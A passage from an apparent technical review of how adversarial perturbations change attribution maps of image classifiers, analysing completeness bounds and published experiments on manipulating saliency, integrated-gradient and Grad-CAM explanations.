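| 8.5, 7.5 | monkey | 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 10, 9 | monkey | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 13, 7 | monkey | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3, 3.5 | fish | −0.5 | 7 | 0.5 | 6.5 |

In the last row the class attack has succeeded even though the fish logit has fallen from 4 to 3.5, because the monkey logit has fallen more. So a successful class attack doesn't have to add importance to the target class, contrary to the third statement in the usual claim. It has to close the gap between the two classes.

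In the row with 13 and 7, by contrast, both maps must change although neither class has gained on the other. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) explains why such changes can be meaningless. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so adding the same function of the picture to every logit leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged, but it can make each logit's gradient almost anything. Two networks that give identical probabilities for every picture can therefore have different maps and different two-class discrepancies.

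Subtracting the fish map from the monkey map removes this ambiguity. Sundararajan and colleagues note that integrated gradients is linear, so the map of a weighted sum of functions is the same weighted sum of their maps. The monkey map minus the fish map is therefore the map of the margin, and anything added equally to both logits cancels. The total of this difference map falls by exactly as much as the margin does, which makes it better than either map alone for tracking evidence that moves between the two classes.

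### Forced shifts and free shifts

The change in a complete map splits exactly into a part that the logit dictates and a part that it doesn't. Let $G$ be the sum of all the increases in the scores of class $c$'s map and $L$ the sum of all the decreases. Completeness makes $G-L$ equal to the change in the logit, so

$$\|I(x',c)-I(x,c)\|_1=G+L=\big|f_c(x')-f_c(x)\big|+2\min(G,L)$$

The first term is a forced shift, which must happen if the logit changes. The second is a free shift, in which attribution moves between pixels without changing the total. For the four-pixel image, the shift is entirely free in version A (0 forced, 18 free) and entirely forced in version B (4 forced, 0 free). If no logit changes, every forced term is zero, and any change in the maps comes from the gradient turning as the image changes, which is the effect that curvature describes.

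Calling the shift "free" means only that the logits don't require it. An attacker may have little control over where the importance moves, and a perturbation built to flip the label will usually rearrange some attribution scores as a side effect.

In *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, Wang and Kong (2023) derive an upper bound on how much the attribution map can change while the label stays the same. If the map changes linearly near the image, as they assume, a perturbation of Euclidean length $\epsilon$ changes it by at most $\epsilon\,\xi_{\max}$, where $\xi_{\max}$ is the rate of change along the direction in which the map changes fastest.

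Wang and Kong then require the label to stay the same and find that the worst case doesn't shrink. Their argument uses the fact that stepping forward or backward along the fastest direction changes a linear map by the same amount. By completeness, the condition that the runner-up class must not overtake is also approximately linear in the perturbation. If stepping forward would let the runner-up win, stepping backward widens the margin, so at least one of the two steps keeps the label.

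This argument covers one rival class at a time. With two rivals, one could rule out the forward step and the other the backward step, so the worst case might be smaller. The linearity assumption held fairly well when Wang and Kong tested integrated gradients on networks trained to resist attacks. Depending on the network, between 0% and 6.2% of the attacked maps changed by more than the bound for perturbations of limited Euclidean length.

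The logits can change while the label stays the same, so Wang and Kong's worst case may include an attribution shift forced by logit changes. For small perturbations, keeping every logit fixed adds one linear condition per class. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values and the network has 10 logits, so there are at least 3,062 independent directions in which no logit changes to first order. This doesn't guarantee that the attribution map changes quickly in any of those directions. Dombrowski and colleagues' attack penalises every change in the output, so it tests more directly whether attributions can shift without logit changes. Ghorbani and colleagues' attack keeps only the label and can mix the two kinds of shift.

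Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object to this kind of mixing. They argue that a test of an attribution method should compare maps only between pictures that the network treats as similar, meaning that the pictures are close in Euclidean distance and their logits for the predicted class differ by no more than a set tolerance. If the maps are complete, that tolerance limits how much the predicted class's map is forced to shift.

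But the definition leaves out the other classes. If the predicted class's logit stays at 10 while the fish logit rises from 4 to 9, the definition is satisfied with a tolerance of zero, even though the fish map must change by 5. Kiourti and colleagues also deliberately set a high tolerance in their experiments, so in practice only the requirement to keep the label limits how far the logit can move. Their scores can therefore still include a good deal of forced shift.

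### Where the bound stops applying

The bound does not determine where the scores change. A forced rise of 3.5 in the fish map could appear on the monkey's face, in the leaves behind it, or evenly across the whole picture. It could also be too small to notice beside the existing scores, because positive and negative scores cancel in the total. If a fish map had positive scores adding up to 104 and negative scores adding up to −100, its logit would be 4, and a forced change of 3.5 would be less than 2% of the sum of the absolute scores. The bound also adds no information beyond the logits, because anyone who has both pictures and the classifier can calculate the fall in the margin without computing a map.

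Scaling a map before display removes the guarantee. In version B of the four-pixel image, the scaled monkey map doesn't change even though the monkey logit falls from 9 to 6. Rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels by importance, would also show no change. Boopathy and colleagues' extension to increasing functions doesn't cover scaling, because their proof needs the same function for both pictures but the scaling factor depends on the picture.

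The bound does not apply to raw gradients. A classifier with two inputs might have a monkey logit of $10x_1$ and a fish logit of $10x_2$. Moving from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6) changes the logits from 6 and 4 to 4 and 6, so the label flips. The gradient maps are (10, 0) for monkey and (0, 10) for fish at both points, so the discrepancy is zero. With integrated gradients and a black baseline, the monkey map changes from (6, 0) to (4, 0) and the fish map from (0, 4) to (0, 6). The discrepancy is then 2, exactly half the fall in the margin.

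Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) explain the difference in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* by separating local methods, such as the gradient, from global methods, which describe what each input contributed relative to a baseline. Only global scores can add up to the output.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that, for ReLU networks in general, no map that is constant within each linear region, as the gradient is, can be complete. Completeness there requires only that the map and the picture together determine the output, which is a weaker condition than in Proposition 1. Networks without constant terms can meet it with a plain gradient. The two-input classifier is one of these networks, yet its gradient maps didn't change when the label flipped.

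In Sarpong and Commey's comparison, SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of an image, also lacks completeness. Layer-wise relevance propagation satisfies completeness, and so does DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a baseline image. Ancona and colleagues show that DeepLIFT loses completeness in networks that multiply activations together, such as some recurrent networks. Attention layers also multiply activations, so the bound probably isn't guaranteed for DeepLIFT on a vision transformer.

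A user who sees only the predicted class's map sees only one of the two terms in the discrepancy, even if the map is complete and unscaled. When the monkey and fish logits go from 10 and 4 to 8.5 and 7.5, the monkey map accounts for 1.5 of the 5 units of forced change. When they go from 10 and 4 to 10 and 9, it accounts for none, and every pixel of the map can stay the same while the fish logit more than doubles.

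## Experiments that change the map and keep the label

In theory, an attacker can change the attribution map of the predicted class without changing any logit. Two studies tried this on trained image classifiers. Ghorbani and colleagues (2017) tested how much the map can change, and Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) tested whether an attacker can choose what it looks like.

### Making the map as different as possible

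Ghorbani and colleagues look for the perturbation that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ \Delta\big(I(x,y),\,I(x+\delta,y)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_i|\delta_i|\le\epsilon\ \text{ and the same label for } x \text{ and } x+\delta$$

where $\Delta$ measures how different two maps are. Both maps are for the predicted class $y$, and their scores add up to one. The researchers tried three versions of $\Delta$. In the top-k attack, the aim is to shrink the share of importance held by the $k$ pixels that were most important at the start. In the centre-of-mass attack, it is to push the map's balance point as far as possible across the picture. In the attack on a chosen region, it is to raise the share of importance inside an area that the attacker has picked out. No other class appears in any of these objectives, so nothing in the attack rewards evidence for a different label.

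The search takes many small steps, each in the direction that increases $\Delta$, and returns the picture with the largest change among those that still have the original label. Because the procedure selects for unchanged labels, the main result is how far the maps moved under that restriction. Since a relu network has no useful second derivatives, the researchers computed the steps on a copy with softplus functions and then tested the pictures on the original network. The pictures also changed the maps there while keeping the label, so the theory's reliance on smoothed networks is less of a problem in practice than it seems.

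The attacks were run on 512 randomly chosen pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, had classified all of them correctly. The attribution maps were computed with the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

The baseline was random noise that moved every colour value up or down by $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 8$ on the 0 to 255 scale, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000, for all three methods. Because this noise was not designed to change the attributions, a low top-k intersection alone does not show that an image was attacked.

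The noise mostly disturbed fine detail, and Ghorbani and colleagues note that it did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps. The 1,000 most important pixels are about 2% of a 224 by 224 image, and they tend to be scattered. If the brightest point on a monkey's ear moves by one pixel, the top-k intersection falls, even though a person would still see the same bright ear. This is one reason researchers dispute the metric.

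The top-k and centre-of-mass attacks changed the attribution maps far more than noise did. The two attacks were about equally strong by top-k intersection and rank correlation, but the researchers judged that the centre-of-mass attack changed the maps' appearance more. They also found that the distance the centre of mass moved matched their impression of a changed map better than the other measures did. The centre-of-mass attack maximises this distance, so its lead on that measure is unsurprising.

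Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Averaging gradients along a path probably helps but does not make the method robust, since random noise alone displaced most of its top 1,000 pixels.

CIFAR-10 pictures resisted the attacks better than ImageNet pictures. Ghorbani and colleagues take this as support for their argument that maps become more fragile as the number of input dimensions grows. The result fits that argument, but the networks differed too. The researchers had trained the CIFAR-10 network themselves, and its design was different from SqueezeNet's, which could also explain the greater resistance.

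In one example of the attack on a chosen region, SqueezeNet correctly labelled a photograph "trailer truck". The researchers chose the cloud above the truck as the target region and perturbed the picture with a budget of 8. The maps of all three methods then concentrated on the cloud, and the label was still "trailer truck". The researchers give no average for this attack because somebody has to choose a region for each picture, so the evidence for it consists of examples.

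Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the map is still correct after the perturbation, and they seem right. A gradient map shows how sensitive the logit is to small changes in one particular picture, and the truck logit is now most sensitive to changes in the cloud. A user would be wrong to read the bright cloud as the reason for the label.

### What the first experiment leaves open about classes

Ghorbani and colleagues report that the attacks didn't significantly change the confidence of the predictions. Stable confidence only loosely limits how much evidence can have moved to another class. Suppose a classifier gives "monkey" a probability of 90% before and after an attack, while "fish" rises from 0.1% to 9% and the other classes lose what fish gains. The confidence is unchanged, but the logit margin between monkey and fish has dropped by 4.5. The attribution maps can't show whether such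 a shift occurred, because the researchers scale all of them to the same total.

One of their side experiments, on influence functions, is more informative here. Influence functions score training pictures, rather than pixels, by how much each one affected the network's answer. The researchers retrained the last layer of a larger network to tell roses from sunflowers, then perturbed test pictures to reduce the influence of the three training pictures that had mattered most. For one sunflower, the most influential training pictures were sunflowers and yellow petals before the perturbation, and pink and red roses after it.

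After the perturbation, the network was more confident that the picture showed a sunflower. With only two classes, confidence depends only on the margin between them, so sunflower's margin over rose must have grown even though the explanation had moved toward rose. This is a single example, and its explanation consists of influential training pictures rather than an attribution map. On average over 200 test pictures, about two of the five most influential training pictures stayed in the top five at a perturbation budget of 8.

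### Copying a chosen map

Dombrowski and colleagues start from a picture $x$ and a target map $h^t$, and change the picture to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}=\big\|h(x')-h^t\big\|^2+\gamma\,\big\|g(x')-g(x)\big\|^2$$

Here $h(x')$ is the map of the perturbed image, $g$ is the network's outputs for all classes, and $\gamma$ balances the two terms. The first term pulls the map toward the target, while the second keeps the output for every class near its original value.

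The formula does not limit the size of the perturbation. The search starts at the original image and moves away in small steps. The researchers checked the results afterwards, and by three measures of similarity the perturbed images stayed very close to the originals. But without a common limit, the experiment does not reliably show which attribution method is most robust, since a method could match the target well simply because its image had been changed more.

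In "Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" (2019), Dombrowski and colleagues attacked six attribution methods on VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet: the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and pattern attribution, which passes the score back through the network using patterns learned from the training data. For each method, they perturbed 100 random images, pairing each with another random image whose attribution map the perturbed image was meant to reproduce.

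The maps came to resemble their targets closely for all six methods, and all the labels stayed the same. The median change in the class probabilities, measured as Euclidean distance, was about 0.001 for every method. The researchers got comparable results for gradient maps on three other convolutional networks (ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121). They also trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and manipulated its relevance propagation maps, which they illustrate with two pictures.

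Perturbing the dog picture to match a cat's map worked. The picture still looks like the same dog, but its map now shows the cat. The bright pixels are the ones that matter for the "dog" output, not the "cat" output, although they lie where the cat's outline was in another photograph.

The probabilities partly confirm this. If the whole list moves by 0.001, the probability of any cat class can have risen by at most a tenth of a percentage point. But a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand would fit within that limit, and it would mean that the cat logit had gained 6.9 on the others. In their comparison of network designs, Dombrowski and colleagues kept the logits themselves approximately constant, which rules out such a gain. Any movement in a complete map is then nearly all free shift.

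In another of their examples, the target was a picture of the sentence "this explanation was manipulated", and the perturbed image's map spelled it out. No ImageNet class corresponds to that sentence, so the change in the map can't be explained as evidence moving to another class. An attacker could make the map show a cat in the same way, and that shape would not be evidence of how the classifier recognizes cats.

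Dombrowski and colleagues constrained their search to hold the class outputs fixed, and it succeeded. This shows that an attribution map can change while the class evidence stays the same, but not that the evidence always stays the same when the map changes. An attacker who drops the second term of the formula, which holds the outputs fixed, may well shift both.

### Reruns and transfer to other methods

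Later researchers mostly treat the effect as established. Zhang and McMillan (2025), for example, mention it in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* as background to a different problem. Some have repeated the attack while testing new attribution methods. *Respect the model* (2024) applied the Dombrowski procedure to five established methods, including integrated gradients and relevance propagation. In its example, a goldfish disappeared from the established methods' maps but stayed visible in the proposed method's map. Researchers presenting a new method have an interest in that outcome, but the result for the older methods matches what others found.

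*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) comes closest to a failed replication. It reports the same kind of attack on a wider range of methods, and the attack could manipulate most of them. The exceptions were LIME and Anchor on CIFAR-10, neither of which uses the network's gradient. LIME repeatedly hides parts of the image, records how the output responds, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Anchor looks for a set of parts that is enough to keep the prediction the same.

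The researchers designed perturbations against only two methods, the gradient and integrated gradients, and reused the perturbed images to test the others. LIME and Anchor withstood these perturbations, but the experiment did not include attacks designed against either method, so it does not show that they are immune. The results do support Ghorbani and colleagues' finding that integrated gradients needs a larger perturbation than the plain gradient.

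An attacker may not know which explanation method the user has chosen, so it matters in practice whether an image altered to fool one method also fools others. Reports disagree on this. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) reports that Zhang and co-workers concluded in 2018 that attacks on maps don't transfer well between methods. *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (2020) hypothesises that this is because the attacks exploit spots where the gradient varies strongly, and proposes combining several methods for protection.

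But in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, which tested a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet pictures, perturbations built against gradient maps also changed the maps from integrated gradients. They changed these maps more than those of two methods that average gradients over a neighbourhood of the picture. The reused pictures in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* also fooled most methods. It is plausible that attacks transfer between methods that use the same gradients and fail on those that don't. If so, comparing a gradient map with integrated gradients protects a user less than comparing either with LIME, though nobody in these experiments attacked such a pair together.

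### Attacks without access to the network

The experiments so far assume an attacker with access to the network and its gradients. In *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022) assume an attacker who can only submit pictures and see the class probabilities and the map, as a customer of an online service might. The objective is the same two-term Dombrowski loss. Without gradients, the attacker adds random perturbations to the current picture, submits the results, and moves the picture toward the perturbations that scored best. The attacker repeats this for up to 50,000 queries.

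They tested it on 100 random pairs of pictures in each setting, using two networks trained on ImageNet and two trained on CIFAR-100, a 100-class counterpart to CIFAR-10. Every picture kept its predicted label, and they describe the final maps in their examples as essentially identical to the target maps.

That description is probably too generous for the average case. On ImageNet with VGG-16, the mean squared error between the final map and the target was 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, which means a typical error of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ per pixel. If the map's scores add up to one, as they do in the Dombrowski experiments, that is more than the average pixel's score of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵. The bright areas may still match well, because a few pixels hold much of the importance. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues themselves note that a smaller error did not always mean a more convincing attack, and they ask for a better measure.

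Increasing the number of queries from 10,000 to 50,000 in the same setting reduced the error in the map by about a third, but more than tripled the distance between the perturbed picture and the original. Nothing in the objective keeps the picture close to the original, so an attacker who continues gets a slightly better map but a more visible perturbation. In many runs the map stopped improving after about 25,000 queries.

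Vitrack Tamam and colleagues conclude that the gradient is the least robust method and guided backpropagation the most robust. Their results support this on three of the four networks, but on Inception-v3, guided backpropagation and the gradient were the two easiest methods to manipulate. Because the ranking changes with the network, it is a weak basis for choosing a method.

The attack that Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) describe in *eXIAA* needs even less computation because it involves no search, and they also tested it on a vision transformer. The attacker finds the original picture's runner-up class, the one with the second-highest probability, and takes another picture that the network assigns to that class with high confidence. The map of that second picture shows which colour values matter most for the runner-up class. The attacker then blends those values faintly into the original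 picture at the same positions.

The perturbation was tested on ImageNet with ResNet-18 and ViT-B16, a standard vision transformer, and compared with random noise. The table gives the change in the attribution map for a blending weight of 6% and a method that averages DeepLIFT over several baselines. The change is the sum of all absolute changes divided by the total of the original map, so two maps with positive scores, equal totals and no overlap would differ by 200%.

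| Share of the runner-up's positive pixels blended in | ResNet-18, attack | ResNet-18, noise | ViT-B16, attack | ViT-B16, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.8% | 21.8% | 45.4% | 21.6% |
| 5% | 39.8% | 41.2% | 87.1% | 43.0% |
| 20% | 66.9% | 58.1% | 129.3% | 68.7% |
| 80% | 87.7% | 72.1% | 156.9% | 89.4% |

The transformer's maps moved much further than ResNet-18's, and on the transformer the attack clearly beat noise. Pesce and colleagues point out that transformers are known for predictions that are robust to noise, but that their maps evidently aren't as robust. On ResNet-18 the attack was weaker than noise when it used few pixels, and only moderately stronger when it used many. The researchers write that their method significantly outperforms the baseline, but it doesn't in the first two rows for ResNet-18.

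The measure also counts uniform changes in brightness, because Pesce and colleagues don't scale the two maps to the same total before comparing them. A map that became 50% brighter everywhere would count as 50% changed, although every pixel kept its rank. Some of the large figures for the transformer may reflect changes in brightness. Comparing each map with a scaled copy of itself would have shown how much of the change was in brightness.

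Dombrowski and colleagues penalise any change in the output, whereas Pesce and colleagues also add material from a rival class, to move the prediction slightly toward it, they say. In the settings shown in the table, confidence in the predicted class changed by an average of 0.8 to 5.6 percentage points. At the strongest settings, the average for ResNet-18 reached 16.8 points, which doesn't fit well with the paper's claim that the probabilities stay unchanged. The number of labels that flipped can't be determined from an average.

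So some class evidence probably did move in these experiments, though their measurements cover only the predicted class, its map and its confidence. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, pictures from the runner-up class changed the maps at least as much as pictures from any other class. Evidence for the runner-up may help displace the map, but it is equally possible that the network responds strongly to features of the class it ranks second, wherever they appear in the picture. Telling these explanations apart would require recording the runner-up's logit and computing its map as well.

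## Experiments that push an image toward a chosen wrong class

To turn the label "monkey" into "fish", an attacker has to close the gap between two logits, so researchers who study class attacks have a reason to record both. The clearest evidence that importance leaves the true class and goes to the target class comes from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*. They ran four attacks on ImageNet pictures, using two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and Inception-v3. Three of the attacks are variants of one search:

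$$\min_{\delta}\ \lambda\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{j\neq t}f_j(x+\delta)-f_t(x+\delta),\ -\kappa\Big)$$

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second falls as the score of the target class $t$ rises relative to the highest score among the other classes, and stops falling once the target leads by $\kappa$, which Xu and colleagues set to 1. The C&W attack (named after Carlini and Wagner) uses this form. EAD adds a penalty that pushes many changes to zero, and Str uses a penalty that leaves whole patches unchanged. The fourth attack, IFGSM, takes repeated small steps in the direction of the gradient's sign and clips the result to keep the perturbation within a set limit, so it changes nearly every colour value.

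Only the difference between logits counts in this formula, so the attacker is indifferent between lowering the true logit and raising the target logit. *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) models the perturbation as a multiple of the gradient of that difference. Some algebra then gives the split. If $g_t$ and $g_y$ are the gradients of the target and true logits, a small step $\eta(g_t-g_y)$ changes the logits by about

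$$\Delta f_t\approx\eta\big(\|g_t\|^2-g_t^\top g_y\big),\qquad \Delta f_y\approx-\eta\big(\|g_y\|^2-g_t^\top g_y\big)$$

If the two gradients are perpendicular, the target logit rises by as much as the true logit falls when the gradients are equally long, and by 2.25 times as much when the target's gradient is 1.5 times as long. The true logit can even rise during a successful attack if the gradients point in similar enough directions and the target's is much longer. The usual claim therefore describes a common outcome of class attacks, but the balance between the two effects depends on the image and the pair of classes.

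### Undoing the perturbation one patch at a time

Xu and colleagues measure this balance by dividing the attacked picture into patches of 13 by 13 pixels, which makes 529 patches in a picture of 299 by 299 pixels. They put the original pixels back into one patch, leave the rest of the perturbation in place, and run the picture through the network again. With $\delta_P$ for the part of the perturbation inside patch $P$, they compute

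$$d_y=f_y(x'-\delta_P)-f_y(x'),\qquad d_t=f_t(x')-f_t(x'-\delta_P),\qquad r=\log_2\frac{d_t}{d_y}$$

Here $d_y$ is how much the patch lowered the true logit, $d_t$ is how much it raised the target logit, and $r$ is the promotion-suppression ratio. A patch with $r$ above 1 mainly promotes the target class, since its effect on the target logit is more than twice its effect on the true logit. A patch with $r$ below −1 mainly suppresses the true class, and anything in between is balanced.

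As an invented example, suppose the attacked picture has logits of 5 for monkey and 8 for fish, and restoring one patch changes them to 5.5 and 6.5. The patch had lowered the monkey logit by 0.5 and raised the fish logit by 1.5, so $r=\log_2(1.5/0.5)\approx1.58$ and the patch mainly promotes fish. If the fish logit had fallen only to 7.4, $r$ would be about 0.26 and the patch would be balanced.

The method has two weaknesses. Xu and colleagues replace negative values of $d_y$ and $d_t$ with a tiny positive number, so a patch that works against the attack by both measures gets a ratio of 0 and counts as balanced. Their pictures show only the 70% of patches with the largest effects, which should hide most such cases. Restoring one patch at a time can also miss patches that have the same effect. If either of two patches is enough to keep the monkey logit low, restoring one of them changes nothing,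 and both look unimportant.

In the researchers' examples, the suppressing patches correspond to the original class and the promoting patches to the target class. When they attacked a picture of a Japanese spaniel toward "bullfrog", the suppressing patches lay on the dog's face. When they changed the target to "acoustic guitar" or "desktop computer", the promoting patches changed too. In a picture of a hamster and a cup, the attack from "hamster" to "cup" suppressed the hamster's region and promoted the cup's.

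Xu and colleagues also analysed 5,000 adversarial ImageNet pictures across the four attacks and two networks. They found that patches with a stronger perturbation tend to have a larger effect on the logits, and that this correlation is weaker for IFGSM than for the other three attacks. They don't report how many of these patches promote, suppress or do both, so the three-way sorting is based on selected examples.

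Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021) report such shares in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, for C&W attacks on three sizes of ResNet. They credit each perturbed block of pixels with its average contribution to closing the gap between the two logits, taken over many combinations of the other blocks. This accounts for overlapping effects better than restoring patches one at a time. They then merge neighbouring blocks that interact strongly into components, and check which of the two logits each component changes more. The table gives the percentage of components that mainly affect the true class. "Trained to resist" means that the network's training included attacked images.

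| Pictures and training | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ordinary training | 62.8% | 44.0% | 58.2% |
| Birds, trained to resist | 77.9% | 68.4% | 82.8% |
| Mixed objects, ordinary training | 34.9% | 43.8% | 31.6% |
| Mixed objects, trained to resist | 55.3% | 63.1% | 48.2% |

Both effects are common in every row, which supports Xu and colleagues. In ordinary networks, between 37% and 68% of the components mainly affect the target class, and the share falls in every network trained to resist attacks. Wang and colleagues conclude that attacks on resistant networks tend to lower the true class's score instead of raising the target's. This is too strong for ResNet-50 on mixed objects, where the components split almost evenly. The percentages also count every component equally, regardless of the size of its effect. Because Wang and colleagues take absolute values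 of the logit changes, a component that greatly raised the true logit would count as mainly decreasing it.

Xu and colleagues find that suppressing and promoting patches match the regions that matter for the two classes, but Wang and colleagues find that their components often don't match anything a person would name. One component covered a girl's neck, her hair and some areas with no clear meaning.

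### Maps for both classes, before and after

Xu and colleagues also compute four class activation maps for each example, covering the true class and the target class on both the clean and the attacked picture. This lets them compare maps for the same class before and after the attack. In one example, where the attack changes the label from "badger" to "computer", the brightest region of the badger map dims and the brightest region of the computer map gets stronger. All four maps share one scale, set by the largest value in any of them, so the dimming and brightening are real changes in the scores.

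Boopathy and colleagues illustrate the same suppression and promotion with their monkey and fish example. They perturbed one picture in ten steps and computed maps with CAM, Grad-CAM++ (a refinement of Grad-CAM) and integrated gradients. They print rank correlations beneath the maps, but these ignore uniform dimming or brightening, so readers have to judge suppression and promotion from how the maps of that one picture look.

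Some of this pattern is guaranteed because CAM is complete. Once the label has flipped, the two maps must have changed by at least the amount in Proposition 1. The experiments also show that, in these examples, the true class lost importance and the target gained it, although either change alone could have flipped the label.

An earlier experiment seems to contradict them. Selvaraju and colleagues attacked a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat until VGG-16 gave the label "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰, so the airliner logit was about 46 above the boxer logit. Yet the Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the two animals. Selvaraju and colleagues take this as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise.

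The two findings are compatible, because a heat map drawn on its own scale does not show a uniform loss of importance. Alternatively, the boxer logit may hardly have fallen, since the attack could have produced the same probabilities mostly by raising the airliner logit. In either case, a user could not tell from the dog and cat maps that the network now classified the image as an airliner with near-total confidence.

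Kotyan and Vargas (2021), in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, found that the pattern depends on the kind of attack. They compared Grad-CAM maps for the true class and the wrong class on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which, like IFGSM, makes small changes across the whole picture, strongly distorted the true class's map and moved the wrong class's map toward the region that the true class's map had occupied. An attack that changed a few pixels by a lot left the true class's map almost unchanged, while the wrong class's map shifted toward the altered pixels or away from them. The evidence is about five pictures with no measurements, but it is a reason not to assume that attacks always suppress the true class.

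Attribution maps that don't depend on the class can hide the shift. *Eigen-CAM* (2020) introduces a method that computes its map from the main pattern of activity in the last feature maps, without using the class weights. In two pictures perturbed with DeepFool, an attack that looks for a nearby class boundary, this map stayed almost identical while the Grad-CAM map changed. The paper's explanation is that the perturbation mainly affects the final classification layers. This may be right, but two examples are weak evidence, and if the Grad-CAM maps were computed for the predicted label, some of their change could come from the switch in class.

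### Where the perturbation lies

To go beyond examples, Xu and colleagues use an interpretability score, which measures how much of a perturbation falls on the most important region of a map:

$$\mathrm{IS}(\delta)=\frac{\|B\circ\delta\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

$B$ is a mask that equals 1 where the map's value is in the top 30% and 0 elsewhere, and $\circ$ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. The score is 1 if the whole perturbation lies inside the mask and 0 if none of it does. An evenly spread perturbation has 30% of its squared length inside the mask, so it scores $\sqrt{0.3}\approx0.55$, which is a better reference point than 0.

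The researchers computed the score for all four attacks on 5,000 pictures with ResNet, once against the clean picture's map for the true class and once against the attacked picture's map for the target class. Str scored highest and IFGSM lowest both times, and the choice between CAM, Grad-CAM++ and RISE (a method that hides random parts of the picture) made little difference. This ranking makes sense, since on ResNet IFGSM changed an average of about 266,000 of each picture's 268,203 colour values, while Str changed about 31,000.

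The score measures where the perturbation sits, so it can be high even if no importance moved between classes. The comparison with the target class's map is also partly circular. Some overlap is expected because the attack helped create that map and the layers of a convolutional network respond mostly to nearby pixels. The comparison with the clean image's map doesn't have this problem.

Their refined attacks give more direct evidence that raising the target class's score requires changing a region of its own. When they kept only the patches with the largest effects, the C&W attack on ResNet changed 21,103 colour values instead of 268,117. Every attack still succeeded, and the average Euclidean length of the perturbation rose only from 0.697 to 0.727, so most of the original changes were unnecessary. But in an attack that changed a picture's label from "flatworm" to "knot", allowing changes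 only in the brightest region of the flatworm map raised the largest perturbation of any patch from 0.25 to 1.2.

Xu and colleagues explain that the attack also has to promote "knot", and the pixels for that lie outside the region they allowed it to change. That region covers 30% of the picture, or about 80,000 colour values, several times what the refined attacks needed on average, so its size probably doesn't explain the larger perturbation. This is only one picture, though, and a comparison with another region of the same size would have made the case stronger.

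### Before the label flips

The main limitation of all these experiments is that the label changes. They show importance moving from the true class to the target class in images the classifier gets wrong, but the usual claim is about images it still gets right. A direct test would compute both classes' attribution maps at every step of a targeted attack, or in attacks too weak to succeed. No published study appears to have done either.

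*Now You See It, Now You Dont* (2021), a study of attacks on classifiers of tissue images, plots an image's position among the network's internal features after every step of an attack. The image starts among the true positives and gradually moves to the group of successfully attacked images. The paper compares attribution maps only before and after the attack, not at each step, and they differ clearly.

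Logits change continuously as a perturbation grows, so if an attack moves the margin between monkey and fish from 10 to −1, weaker versions of the same perturbation produce every margin in between. At a margin of 0.5, the picture is still labelled monkey unless a third class has overtaken both. The C&W attack's objective does not reward a target lead above 1, so its final pictures usually lie just beyond the point where the label changes. In this example, the margin would fall by 10 of the total 11 units while the label was still "monkey". For complete maps, the difference between the monkey and fish totals would shrink by the same amount.

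This inference is strong for the totals of complete maps, and it needs no new experiment. It doesn't establish which pixels change, how the gradient map behaves as the image is pushed toward the wrong class, or whether a user looking only at the monkey map would notice.

The nearest measurements of weak attacks come from Chakraborty, Trehan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM*. They trained five networks to recognise 50 people from photographs of their faces, then perturbed the test pictures with a single gradient step designed to cause any error, not a chosen one. They built the perturbations on ResNet-50 and reused them on the other networks. For each picture they compared the Grad-CAM maps before and after the perturbation, using a dissimilarity score from 0 (identical maps) to 1. The table gives the average over all five networks and the figures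 for VGG-16, which lost the least accuracy.

| Perturbation budget | Average accuracy | Average map dissimilarity | VGG-16 accuracy | VGG-16 map dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.9% | 0 | 91.9% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 91.3% | 0.127 | 91.6% | 0.099 |
| 0.05 | 81.4% | 0.220 | 90.9% | 0.117 |
| 0.075 | 69.6% | 0.241 | 89.9% | 0.122 |
| 0.1 | 60.8% | 0.251 | 89.9% | 0.127 |

At the smallest budget, the attack did not reduce average accuracy, but the attribution maps changed half as much as they did at a budget ten times larger. On VGG-16, the attack mostly failed at every budget, and the maps still changed. From these results, a shifted map seems to be a poor sign of failure, at least for small shifts, although Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that networks fail because the regions they rely on shift.

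The results do not show whether evidence moved toward any wrong class, because the attack had no target, the researchers recorded no logits, and they did not compare the perturbations with random noise of the same size. Ghorbani and colleagues had already found that noise alone can change which pixels a map ranks as most important. Part of the early change could therefore have occurred without any class gaining evidence.

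### Whether the perturbation contains the target class

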